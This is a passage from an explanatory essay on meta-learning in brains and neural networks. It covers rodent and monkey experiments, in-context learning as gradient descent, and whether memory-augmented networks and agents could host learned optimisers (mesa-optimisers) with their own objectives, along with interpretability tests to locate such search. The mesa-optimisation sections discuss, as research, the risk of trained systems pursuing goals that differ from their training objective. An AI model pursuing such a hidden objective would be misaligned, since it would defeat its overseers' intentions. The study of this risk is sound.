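A saved state also differs from a written record of events because only this particular network can use it. The state might encode, for example, that the seventh arm is probably best and the second is poor. When Ritter and colleagues supplied the retrieved state as an ordinary input instead of adding it to the cell state, performance fell to chance. They think the 50 extra numbers obscured information about the last action and reward. Adding the saved state to the cell state avoids this problem because the rest of the network already uses those numbers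 as its memory.

The design draws partly on evidence that human episodic memory brings back earlier states of working memory. Ritter and colleagues tested the agent on a version of the two-step task in which a cue could remind it of a particular earlier trial. Its choices showed the same mixture of strategies that Vikbladh and colleagues had found in people. The evidence that the mechanism matches too is weaker. The gate that admits retrieved states averaged 0.365 when the agent chose correctly and 0.358 when it chose wrongly. The difference was statistically reliable, but Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that it is very small and that other processes may be involved.

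The experiments also made retrieval easier than it would be outside the laboratory. The researchers supplied a key to identify each task, whereas a person returning to a half-remembered building has no such label. They also marked where each task ended, so the agent never had to decide when to save.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

If the brain works like these networks, slow learning should depend on lasting changes in connections, while fast learning should continue without them. Hattori and colleagues tested this prediction in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023).

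Mice chose between two spouts, either of which might be loaded with water. In each block of 60 to 80 trials, one spout was more likely to be loaded than the other (60 per cent against 10, or 52.5 against 17.5). A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it. The probabilities changed between blocks without warning, so a mouse had to use recent outcomes to decide which side to favour. The mice became better at this over several weeks of training.

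The researchers then used light to activate a protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme involved in strengthening connections. This prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. They also used light to excite inhibitory neurons, which silenced the region for a few seconds.

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking plasticity after every choice during 30 training sessions | 5 treated, 5 controls | No difference in the first five sessions (P = 0.95); slower learning and weaker use of past rewards after that |
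| Blocking plasticity in alternate sessions after training | 5 | No detectable change in performance or use of past rewards |
| Silencing the region before about 13 per cent of choices after training | 6 treated, 5 controls | Past rewards lost most of their influence on those choices (P = 0.0008) |

The treatment slowed learning in untrained mice but had no detectable effect on expert mice, so it did not simply make the mice less able or willing to do the task. The treated mice's choices began to differ from the controls' only after the fifth session (P < 0.0001), which fits an effect that builds up across sessions.

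The result for experts comes from only five mice, so it could have missed a small effect. The treatment also did not block every kind of plasticity, and it did not affect connections elsewhere in the brain, whereas every weight in the artificial networks was fixed. The experiment therefore shows that expert performance does not need CaMKII-dependent plasticity in this region, but it does not show that neural activity alone can support that performance.

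In the silencing experiment, the mice largely recovered their use of past rewards on the trials after the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced. If the region's ongoing activity had been the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased the record. Another region may have kept a copy, or short-lived changes in connections may have preserved it. Hattori and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex works with other areas that maintain and update these values.

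They also trained five artificial networks on the task and imaged orbitofrontal activity in seven mice. In both, the activity came to represent the value of the last chosen side more strongly and in a more stable pattern. But the networks, unlike the mice, learned to alternate between spouts, which is useful because a spout is more likely to be loaded the longer it is left alone. The signal for the difference in value between the two sides also grew stronger during training in the networks but not in the mice. Both systems therefore combine slow and fast learning, but they did not learn the same strategy.

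### Recordings from rats and monkeys

In the mouse task, a reward was always a reason to value that side more. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which this stops being true in a preprint, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*. Rats searched for food in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. At first, the chance of reward at each port stayed the same for 60 trials at a time. The researchers then introduced a new rule, under which the chance of reward at a patch's ports fell the longer a rat stayed there and recovered when it left.

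The preprint analyses four rats and excludes a fifth, which was trained differently and whose choices the behavioural model fitted poorly. Within a week, the rats began making brief visits to a poorer patch and then returning to the best one, even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. The researchers fitted a model with a depletion factor, which is 1 for a rat that expects no depletion. The factor fell from about 1 to about 0.8, the value that matched the rule.

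The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex and used their activity to estimate how strongly each rat favoured leaving its current patch. On the first day of the new rule, a reward after entering a patch lowered this estimate. By the fifth to seventh days, the estimate rose after a reward, consistent with the rat expecting the patch to run low. Three of the four rats also showed a larger drop in the estimate between leaving a patch and returning to it. This drop came before the rats knew whether they would be rewarded, so it reflected an expectation that the patch had recovered.

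These recordings show that the same outcome came to affect prefrontal activity differently as the rats gained experience, which test scores alone could not show. This is what one would expect if the brain had learned a new way to learn. However, Sun, Comrie and colleagues did not measure or block changes in the connections between neurons. The rats' brains could keep changing throughout the experiment, and the prefrontal activity could reflect learning that happened elsewhere.

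Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues (2026) found a similar increase in speed in a second preprint, *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*. They recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaques while rewards alternately favoured leftward and rightward choices. Early in training, the monkeys took many trials to adjust when the favoured side changed, but once trained, they changed their choices after a single unexpected outcome. This is a limited form of inner learning, since a monkey that knows both situations only has to recognise which one it is in.

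*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* compares monkeys directly with trained recurrent networks on a task of this type. Reviewers at the journal eLife found the comparison interesting but judged the evidence incomplete because of how the researchers trained the networks and analysed their activity.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, extends the meta-learning theory from choosing actions to choosing computations. Its recurrent network learns to balance the benefit of further computation against the resources it uses. In simple choice tasks, the network approximates the best possible strategy and reproduces activity patterns recorded in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex. Choosing what to compute next is more like search than keeping a running estimate of reward is. However, the match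 with recorded activity does not establish that the brain makes these choices by the same steps.

### Learning from examples in a transformer's context

Like recurrent networks, transformers can develop inner learners. Through in-context learning, a language model can often translate a new word after seeing several translated examples in its prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, propose that a transformer can learn in context by carrying out the equivalent of gradient descent within its activations.

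Consider a model with one weight, w, that predicts y by multiplying x by w. The context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is x = 3. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.4, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction is 6. The same answer comes from multiplying each example by the query first:

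(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) = 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

The second calculation is attention without the softmax. The example inputs are the keys, their answers are the values and the new input is the query. A transformer can therefore make the same prediction as gradient descent without calculating w.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) emphasises this distinction and notes that the evidence for learned gradient descent comes from networks trained on random linear regression problems.

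Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on such problems. In most of their experiments, each problem had ten examples, each with ten input numbers. The trained layer performed as well on new problems as one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate, and the two made almost identical predictions. Both got worse to the same degree when the inputs were larger than those used in training.

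After a simple rescaling, the researchers also averaged the trained weights with the ones they had constructed by hand, and the layer performed just as well. This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than equal test scores, because two unrelated solutions would be unlikely to work when averaged.

#### Which algorithm deeper networks learn

Networks with more layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Their predictions matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

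x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x.

The columns of X are the example inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ sets the strength of the transformation. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another. With γ = 0.5, these totals become 0.25 and about 0.19. Gradient descent then converges faster, because a single learning rate suits both directions.

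For a five-layer network, averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the error. The evidence for GD++ in that network is therefore limited to its predictions, which other algorithms might also produce. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and usually need fewer steps. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two accounts are fairly close. Both describe a trained network that improves its answer over successive layers, though by different methods.

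These experiments combined each input and its answer in a single token, which ordinary text does not do. In a further test, inputs and answers alternated as separate tokens, and a transformer with two layers matched one step of gradient descent instead of two. Shortly before the transformer's performance improved, its first layer became sensitive to the token next to each input. This layer had apparently learned to copy each answer to its input, leaving the second layer to perform the gradient step. Induction circuits also begin by linking neighbouring tokens, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

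#### From regression problems to language models

These networks were small, and their problems had exact answers with no noise. Adding the softmax and other standard parts of a transformer weakened the match with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression, and that gradient descent may be one of many ways to learn in context.

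Researchers disagree about whether the account extends to large language models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites one paper whose title includes the claim that language models "implicitly perform gradient descent" and another on whether pretrained transformers really learn this way.

Shuffling the examples can test whether a language model takes one gradient step on the whole context. The sum in the worked example is the same in any order, so a model that took such a step would give the same answer after the shuffle. If the answer changed, the model would have to be doing something else, perhaps updating after each example.

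*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) addresses part of the gap between these simplified layers and ordinary transformers. It proposes that transformers may learn to classify items in context by kernel gradient descent, a version of gradient descent in which each example's influence on an answer depends on its similarity to the query. This would extend the idea to classification but would still not show which algorithm a model learns from ordinary text.

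Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, a description that researchers have debated in online forums. The experiments show an inner learner, because the network adapts to each new problem while its weights stay fixed. It is harder to establish that this learner searches, because a single layer adds up the answers to its examples, weighted by similarity, without comparing alternative solutions. Several layers that improve an estimate step by step come closer to search, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser also requires the network to represent its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues inferred the objective, a small squared error, from the network's match with gradient descent.

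The experiments also don't show a goal different from the one used in training. The network was trained to predict accurately, and the inner process also makes its predictions more accurate. To detect a separate goal, researchers would need a test in which the two goals lead to different behavior, like the blue doors in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze.

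## Where a learned optimiser could sit in a network with external memory

An optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019, needs a search procedure and an internal objective. Any search also needs working state to hold the options and their scores while it runs. These three parts can be in different components, and a network with external memory has several possible places for each.

| Part of the network | Search procedure | Objective | Working state |
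|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | Yes | Yes | No, because they stay fixed during use |
| Activations | They carry it out, as the weights direct | Yes, while they last | Yes |
| Context window | As written instructions | As a written goal | Yes, including plans written out in words |
| Fast weights | Possibly, if writes change how the memory processes its input | Possibly | Yes |
| Table of records | As instructions or program code | As a written goal | Yes, even between sessions |

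A learned optimiser would most likely sit in the slow weights, because they determine how the network processes everything else. Text in the context window or in a record can describe a procedure, but the network can follow it only if training has given it that ability. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser. A table of records cannot search by itself either, because a network or program has to read it first.

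A language-model agent that looks for flights could have the ingredients of an optimiser in three places. A saved note holds the objective of finding the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. The slow weights supply the procedure for comparing flights, and the context window holds the flights and prices found so far. If someone changes "cheapest" to "fastest" in the note, the agent uses the same procedure for a different objective. A more general objective, such as doing what the notes ask, could still be in the slow weights.

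### A bandit agent with a separate store

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, A and B. Its slow weights implement the rule "choose the arm with the better record", and its store records 7 wins in 10 tries for A and 4 in 10 for B. The network reads these counts, computes success rates of 0.7 and 0.4 in its activations, and chooses A. An experimenter can change either the store or the rule.

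| Change | Contents of the store | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A: 7 in 10; B: 4 in 10 | A |
| Wipe the store | Empty | No preference until the agent has tried the arms again |
| Exchange stores with an agent that has had the opposite experience | A: 4 in 10; B: 7 in 10 | B |
| Change the rule in the weights to "choose the arm with the worse record" | A: 7 in 10; B: 4 in 10 | B |

Wiping the store removes what the agent had learned about these arms, but the procedure remains, so the agent can form a new preference from new tries. If two agents exchange stores, each takes on the other's preference without any change to its weights. Their goals do not change, since both still favour whichever arm wins more often and only their evidence about the arms is different. The choice also depends on the agent's rule, because opposite rules lead to opposite choices from the same counts.

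The exchange is simple here because both agents record wins in the same form. Ritter and colleagues' agent saves its internal states instead, so an exchange would make sense only between copies of the same network.

Taken literally, the rule is a very small search, because it scores two options and picks the one with the higher score. But another network could make the same choice without comparing them. It could keep a single number, add 1 when A wins or B loses, subtract 1 when A loses or B wins, and choose A whenever the number is positive. The original records would bring this number to 6. The two networks would disagree if A had won 7 times in 10 and B had won its only try. The first would choose B, whose success rate is 1, while the second would choose A, because its number would be 3. An experimenter who never tried such a case could not tell from the networks' choices which of them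 compares its options.

### Whether learning with fixed weights is evidence of search

The same difficulty arose in a 2020 online debate about Wang and colleagues' prefrontal simulations, in which networks kept learning after the researchers froze their weights. The writer Adam Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation. The researchers had not set out to produce a second learner, and they expected one to appear whenever their three conditions held. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimisers.

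The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory, since the best policy for these tasks has to depend on past rewards. He compared this to an agent that plays the video game Pong and looks at the ball before moving. He accepted that one could describe the trained network as a new learning algorithm, but objected that its behaviour gave almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search.

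Hubinger agreed that the experiments were not evidence about the networks' internal structure. This is compatible with his paper's description of the experiments as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he stressed that his definition is "very mechanistic", so an outside observer cannot apply it by counting rewards.

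Another participant suggested that a simple rule might be enough, such as choosing 90 per cent of the time the image with the most reward over the last ten steps, and a random image otherwise. Others thought this underestimated the networks, whose internal activity seemed to track everything the best possible learner would need. *Meta-learned models of cognition* cites results showing that this kind of training can produce Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which make the best use of the evidence given what was likely beforehand.

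Even optimal learning need not involve search during use. If the payoff probabilities stay constant, the bandit agent needs only the four counts of wins and losses, and can ignore their order. If it starts by treating every payoff probability as equally likely, its best estimates of the chance of a win on the next try are 8/12 for A and 5/12 for B. Gradient descent could do the searching in advance, during training, by finding weights that turn the four counts directly into a good choice of arm, which is sometimes the less familiar one.

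Scholl's reply relied partly on the brain. If the prefrontal cortex searches, and if it acquired its learning procedure as Wang and colleagues propose, then the only highly capable general learner we know of is an example of one learner producing another that searches. The argument is reasonable, but each premise needs its own evidence. People can clearly compare plans, and damage to the prefrontal cortex can impair planning. But the simulations match the brain mainly in function, which is weak support for the claim that dopamine produced the procedure. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, prefers the term "steered optimizer" for a learner that keeps receiving rewards as it runs.

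Scholl also found it hard to imagine how a trained network could quickly find its way out of unfamiliar mazes without anything that deserved to be called search. This is a better example than the bandit, because a maze has many routes and a fixed reaction to each situation would cover few of them. But "search" can mean either exploring the maze itself or comparing routes internally before moving. Only the second fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and a network can explore well without doing this if it follows a rule such as avoiding corridors it has already visited.

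### Search and control

*Selection vs Control*, an earlier essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, draws a distinction that explains part of this disagreement. A selection process can generate and evaluate many options before settling on one, while a control process acts on the single situation it is in, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. The essay says that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control. It adds that a controller need not represent its objective, so an observer may have to infer what the controller is optimising.

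Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks. In mesa-search, the network evaluates possible actions or plans internally, while in mesa-control it uses learned responses that push events towards some outcome. The bandit agent that compares success rates performs a minimal form of search, and the agent with a single running number is a controller. Either agent could keep its numbers in an external store, so finding the store would not show which kind of process uses it.

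A controller does not work out new strategies from a model of the world, but Demski doubted that this was enough reassurance, because a controller that also learns can adapt to situations its training did not cover. His example was a network that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts two days, a network that expects rain after the first wet day has only learned a fact. If the usual length of rainy spells keeps changing, a good predictor has to estimate the current pattern from recent days, which looks more like learning. With enough changing patterns, the predictor starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, even though it may never compare actions or plans.

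The boundaries of search are also unclear. *Searching for Searching for Search* compares several search algorithms to find a tight definition, but ends up with one too broad to be useful. It proposes looking for the sub-steps of search instead. In the bandit agent, these would be reading each arm's record, calculating a score and comparing the scores. An experimenter can look for each of these in a network without first defining search.

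Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that push consistently towards an unsafe objective. They assumed that a system that searches would have coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for having them. Evidence that a network is only a controller would therefore rule out mesa-optimisation as they define it, but not the danger that worried them.

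### How memory could make a learned search more likely

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training might produce a network that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total. A network that performs x bits of optimisation on each task costs f(x) bits to produce, and training spreads the rest over N tasks that each need a different policy. The optimisation applied to each task is then

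(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 tasks, a network that does no optimisation of its own gets 20 bits per task from training, while one with x = 10 has only its own 10 bits. With 20 tasks, the first network gets 5 bits per task and the second still has 10. A greater variety of tasks therefore favours a network that does its own optimising. The bandit experiments have this variety to some extent, because each episode brings new payoff probabilities. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

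Memory lets a network save intermediate results and continue a search over several steps, so the network itself can do more optimisation than one that has to finish its calculation in a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect recurrent networks and Neural Turing Machines to be more likely than simpler designs to become mesa-optimisers. They called networks that keep state from one episode to the next "currently completely hypothetical", but Ritter and colleagues had built a small one the year before, and language-model agents that keep notes between sessions now do something similar.

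More storage alone does not create a reason to search. Ritter and colleagues' agent would benefit equally from its external memory whether it searched or followed learned rules. Designers can also reduce the benefit of a learned search by building in their own optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tree search, which game-playing programs use to examine possible moves.

### How to classify Titans

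Titans has a built-in optimiser of a different kind, the gradient descent that updates its small memory network. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because such algorithms search through possible parameters, so this update qualifies. But Behrouz and colleagues wrote the algorithm, so Titans optimises by design.

Training shapes the objective by setting the slow weights that produce the keys and values, which determine what the memory has to recall. The designers fixed the objective's form, a squared recall error. Suppose each input has two numbers, one for its topic and one for its punctuation, and training sets the value weights to (1, 0). The value then contains only the topic, so the memory can reach zero error without storing any punctuation. Behrouz and colleagues call the key and value weights hyperparameters of the inner loss, meaning settings that the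 inner process uses but does not change.

Titans is therefore a mixed case, with a hand-written optimiser and a partly learned objective. The term "mesa-optimisation" could reasonably cover any system with a learned objective, even if engineers supplied the algorithm. But the distinction is still useful in practice, because an engineer working on Titans knows which equation defines the recall error and can measure it at every step. If training had produced both the search and its objective, the engineer would first have to find them among the weights.

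This built-in search is over settings of the memory's weights, not over actions. At each step, the gradient indicates how to change those weights to recall the current value better. It does not account for how the model's next output might affect later inputs, so the update does not favour steering a conversation towards text that is easy to remember. A Titans model could also learn to search over actions. As in other networks, that procedure would most likely be in its slow weights and activations, though the small network would hold some of the information the procedure used.

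*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) treats Titans as one of a family of models that learn from their context by reducing an error. Most of these models take a single step based on the latest inputs. Each layer of the later MesaNet design optimises more thoroughly, by calculating the matrix with the lowest total error over everything so far, allowing for gradual forgetting. Suppose the key 1 arrives first with the value 1 and then with 0. A full delta-rule correction would leave the memory returning 0, because it responds only to the latest pair. Without forgetting or a penalty on large weights, a MesaNet layer would return ½, which minimises the total squared error.

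MesaNet's solver runs until its answer is accurate enough, so it takes more steps on some inputs than on others. This makes it a clear example of optimisation inside a running network. Despite its name, MesaNet, like Titans, is not a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because engineers built its solver.

### Memory the network writes and history it receives

Participants in the 2020 debate also asked whether a transformer without a recurrent state could contain the same kind of inner learner as a recurrent network. One argument that it could was that a recurrent state is only a summary of past inputs, so a large enough transformer that receives the whole history can recompute that summary at every step.

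The argument fails if the state contains something that cannot practically be recovered from the history. Suppose a network picks a secret number z at random and outputs f(z), where f is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Later it has to output z. A recurrent network can keep z in its state, but a transformer whose history contains only f(z) would have to reverse f. If the history also included the random numbers used to pick z, the transformer could recompute z.

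Demski pointed to a more practical difference. A recurrent network controls its own memory, whereas GPT-3, a language model of that time, did not control the history it was given. Control here means that the trained weights determine what the memory keeps, and does not imply intention. Training can teach a recurrent network to preserve one detail for a thousand steps and drop the rest. In an ordinary chat with a language model, a separate program saves the conversation and sends it back to the model with each new message, and a person can edit the text in between. The model still has some influence over this history, because its own replies are part of it.

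Notes that an agent writes for itself weaken the contrast further. If the bandit agent is a language model, it might end a session by writing "A won 7 of 10, B won 4 of 10" and read the note a week later. Its slow weights determine what it keeps, as in a recurrent network. It could also save a list of plans it has already rejected and continue the search from there. Unlike a recurrent state, the note is in words, so the agent shares control of it with people, who can read, correct or delete it, and with the surrounding program, which controls whether the agent sees it again.

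Readable notes make the working state easier to inspect, but they may leave out the calculation behind a choice. If an agent wrote down only "prefer A", a reader couldn't tell whether the preference came from a comparison of success rates, a running count or an instruction. The agent would also lack the evidence it needs to judge how much one more failure should count.

### Tests that would locate the process

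An experimenter can change one part of a network at a time and see what happens to learning and choice.

| Test | Result to look for | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the slow weights | The agent still learns about new arms | Learning takes place in some other part | Which part, and whether the agent searches |
| Clear the memory | The preference disappears but the agent can relearn it | The memory held the experience, and the procedure is elsewhere | What kind of procedure it is |
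| Exchange memories between two copies | Each copy takes on the other's preference | The memory carries the preference | Whether it holds evidence or a goal |
| Block writes but allow reads | Old preferences last but new ones do not | Lasting learning depends on writing | Where the agent works out what to write |
| Clamp activations, by fixing chosen units at set values | A higher score for one option changes the choice | Those units contribute to the choice | Whether the agent considers consequences further ahead |

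A further step after the exchange could test whether the store holds evidence or a goal. Suppose an agent receives the store that favours B, which records 7 wins in 10 for B and 4 in 10 for A, and B then stops winning. After eight losses in a row, B's record is 7 in 18, just below A's, so an agent that treats the store as evidence should switch to A, while an agent whose store held the goal "choose B" would keep choosing B.

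Negative results need similar care. Freezing the slow weights of Titans leaves its small network free to change, so the experimenter would have to freeze that network too before concluding that learning takes place in the activations. A network may also fail after its memory is cleared because it has never run with an empty memory, rather than because it has lost information. Replacing the contents with a valid memory from another task would help distinguish these explanations. The agent may also keep a second copy of the information, as the mice in Hattori and colleagues' experiment may have done.

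Clamping provides the most direct evidence about search. In the bandit agent that compares success rates, an experimenter could leave the store unchanged and raise the activity that represents B's score from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent should then choose B. The agent with a single running number has no separate score for B to raise. For a longer search, the experimenter would need to find activity that represents an action's predicted result before the agent acts, and show that changing the prediction changes the action.

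Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on built-in optimisers. Di Nepi and colleagues froze all of a Titans model except its memory. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports a complementary test on models of the same family, in which the slow weights stayed unchanged and the inner process took more gradient steps on each input. The memory then matched values to keys more accurately, but the models did worse at their actual tasks, both in language and in generating new views of a scene.

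The paper concludes that these inner updates do not work as a memory that stores and retrieves items. Improving recall made the network worse, which is strong evidence that accurate recall is not the objective of the network as a whole, but weaker evidence that the updates store nothing useful. Training had adapted the slow weights to memories produced by the original number of steps, so those weights may not have been able to make good use of memories produced with extra steps. If retraining the slow weights with the larger number of steps restored performance, this mismatch would be the likelier explanation.

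## The claim that subcortical circuits steer the cortex

Engineers usually train a network on a score they define, such as the error in predicting the next word or the points won in a game. Nobody computes such a score for an animal, so most of the signals that train its brain must come from the brain itself. In the meta-learning theory of the prefrontal cortex, dopamine delivers these signals, but the theory does not explain what computes the reward. Byrnes's theory of the steering subsystem is an attempt to explain this.

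### What lies on each side of the line

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through experience. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which adds about 10 per cent. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and works from birth.

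In 2020 Byrnes wrote that the subcortex steers the neocortex, but "cortex against subcortex" is a misleading shorthand for the division between learning and steering, because the learning subsystem includes the striatum and cerebellum, which lie beneath the cortex, as well as the hippocampus.

In Byrnes's account, the genome specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the learning rate in each region, but not the learned content. Learning from scratch is therefore different from starting as a blank slate. By this definition, even an empty flash drive learns from scratch, because nobody can read anything useful from it until someone has written to it.

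*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) compares the steering subsystem to business logic, which is code for specific practical requirements, such as which documents a company must attach to its tax return in Texas. When an animal is undernourished, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain. It can also act without the learning subsystem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run.

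Such a reflex needs its own sensory processing. The visual cortex might learn to recognise an expanding dark shape overhead, but the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will represent it, so it cannot connect them to the escape circuit. Byrnes argues that this is why visual information goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. On his account, humans and squirrels have similar learning algorithms but behave differently largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

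### One signal through the loop

The steering subsystem has no innate code for a friend, a debt or a professional reputation, yet these can all affect how a person feels. The researcher Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer to this problem in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. They take their inputs from the learning subsystem, and inputs that don't help the prediction lose their influence.

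Suppose a mouse lives where jays call just before a hawk attacks. The innate detector outputs 1 when it detects the hawk and 0 when it detects clear sky. A Thought Assessor receives one input for the call and another for the sound of wind, and its prediction is the sum of the weights of the sounds present. After each event, the weight of every sound present changes by half the prediction error.

| Event | Prediction | Innate signal | New weight for the call | New weight for wind |
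|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call and wind, then a hawk | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wind alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Call and wind, then a hawk | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Wind alone | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

If the mouse runs whenever the prediction exceeds 0.8, it will run the next time it hears the call and the wind together, because their weights add up to 0.81. The wind alone will not make it run. The genome specified the response to a looming shape, and experience extended that response to a sound.

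A mouse that reaches its burrow early never sees the hawk, so a simple learner would treat every such escape as a false alarm and gradually stop associating the jays' call with danger. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem can either accept the prediction, in which case there is no error and the weights stay the same, or override it. If the jays begin calling at harmless animals and the mouse has a clear view of the sky, the innate detector can override the prediction with a 0, and the weight for the call falls.

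The prediction can also affect rewards. Marblestone's example is a person who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The steering subsystem cannot represent "admired scientist", but a Thought Assessor that has learned to predict the subsystem's reactions can connect this learned idea to an innate negative signal, which then shapes what the person learns next.

### Marblestone's case for many training signals

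Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, and that these train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is a measure of error that learning reduces. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have paid much less attention to what the training signals should be.

He argues that survival and reproduction are poor training signals because an animal that fails at either learns of it too late. Evolution therefore had to produce intermediate rewards for food and warmth, but also for play, exploration and social contact, whose benefits may come much later. Different species need different rewards. A young bird that depends on its parents has to learn to follow them, while a beaver may benefit from a reward for picking up sticks.

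A simple innate signal can also lead to a complicated concept. Marblestone cites a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for events where one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the detector can supply training examples of hands. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then use hands to work out where someone is looking.

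The fruit fly provides some of the clearest evidence that a brain can have many training signals. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which project to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. Each kind carries a different combination of information about the fly's internal state and surroundings. These signals are far more specialised than a single reward signal for the whole brain, but far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes suggests for mammals.

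In songbirds, a training signal can depend on learned information. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond when a note is closer to the memorised version, or further from it, than before. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The urge to copy may be innate, but the bird judges each note against a memory. These findings show that a brain can generate rewards from internal comparisons, but not that the circuits Byrnes proposes generate them.

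Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects. Even if he is right about animals, an artificial learner might not need many signals. He acknowledges that language models improved enormously through general methods, large amounts of data and computing power, with an architecture that takes little from the brain.

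### What the cell atlases add

If evolution built many separate drives and reflexes into the steering subsystem, its cells might be unusually varied. Researchers can now check this by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells. Several atlases of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, used this method to sort its cells into thousands of types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026), of Harvard and the Broad Institute, interpret the results using Byrnes's division. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

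The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety of neuron types is in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (an output region of the basal ganglia). Regions on the learning side mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with power laws. If a region has N neurons and T types, then

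T = aNᵇ,

where a is a constant and b determines how quickly variety grows with size. They report that b is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. To illustrate the difference, a tenfold increase in neurons would multiply the number of types by about 1.6 if b were 0.2, and by about 16 if b were 1.2.

They argue that the learning subsystem grows by replication, much as engineers enlarge a network by adding units of the same kind. The human cortex doubled relative to the chimpanzee's over about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. The steering subsystem grows by diversification, because each new reflex or drive may need its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while adjusting for breathing and what is in the mouth.

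The atlases support the claim that evolution specified many distinct components in these deep regions. That variety is harder to explain if the hypothalamus and brainstem are general-purpose learners like the cortex. But gene activity does not reveal what a cell computes. Two cells with the same gene activity can do different jobs if their connections differ, and the number of cell types in a region does not show whether any of them trains the cortex.

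The retina has dozens of distinct cell types in precise circuits, and many of them compute a specific visual feature, but it processes images rather than supplying rewards. High diversity can therefore be a sign of specialised processing of any kind. The thalamus is also an awkward case, because the atlases group it with the diverse regions, while Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's own learning and inference.

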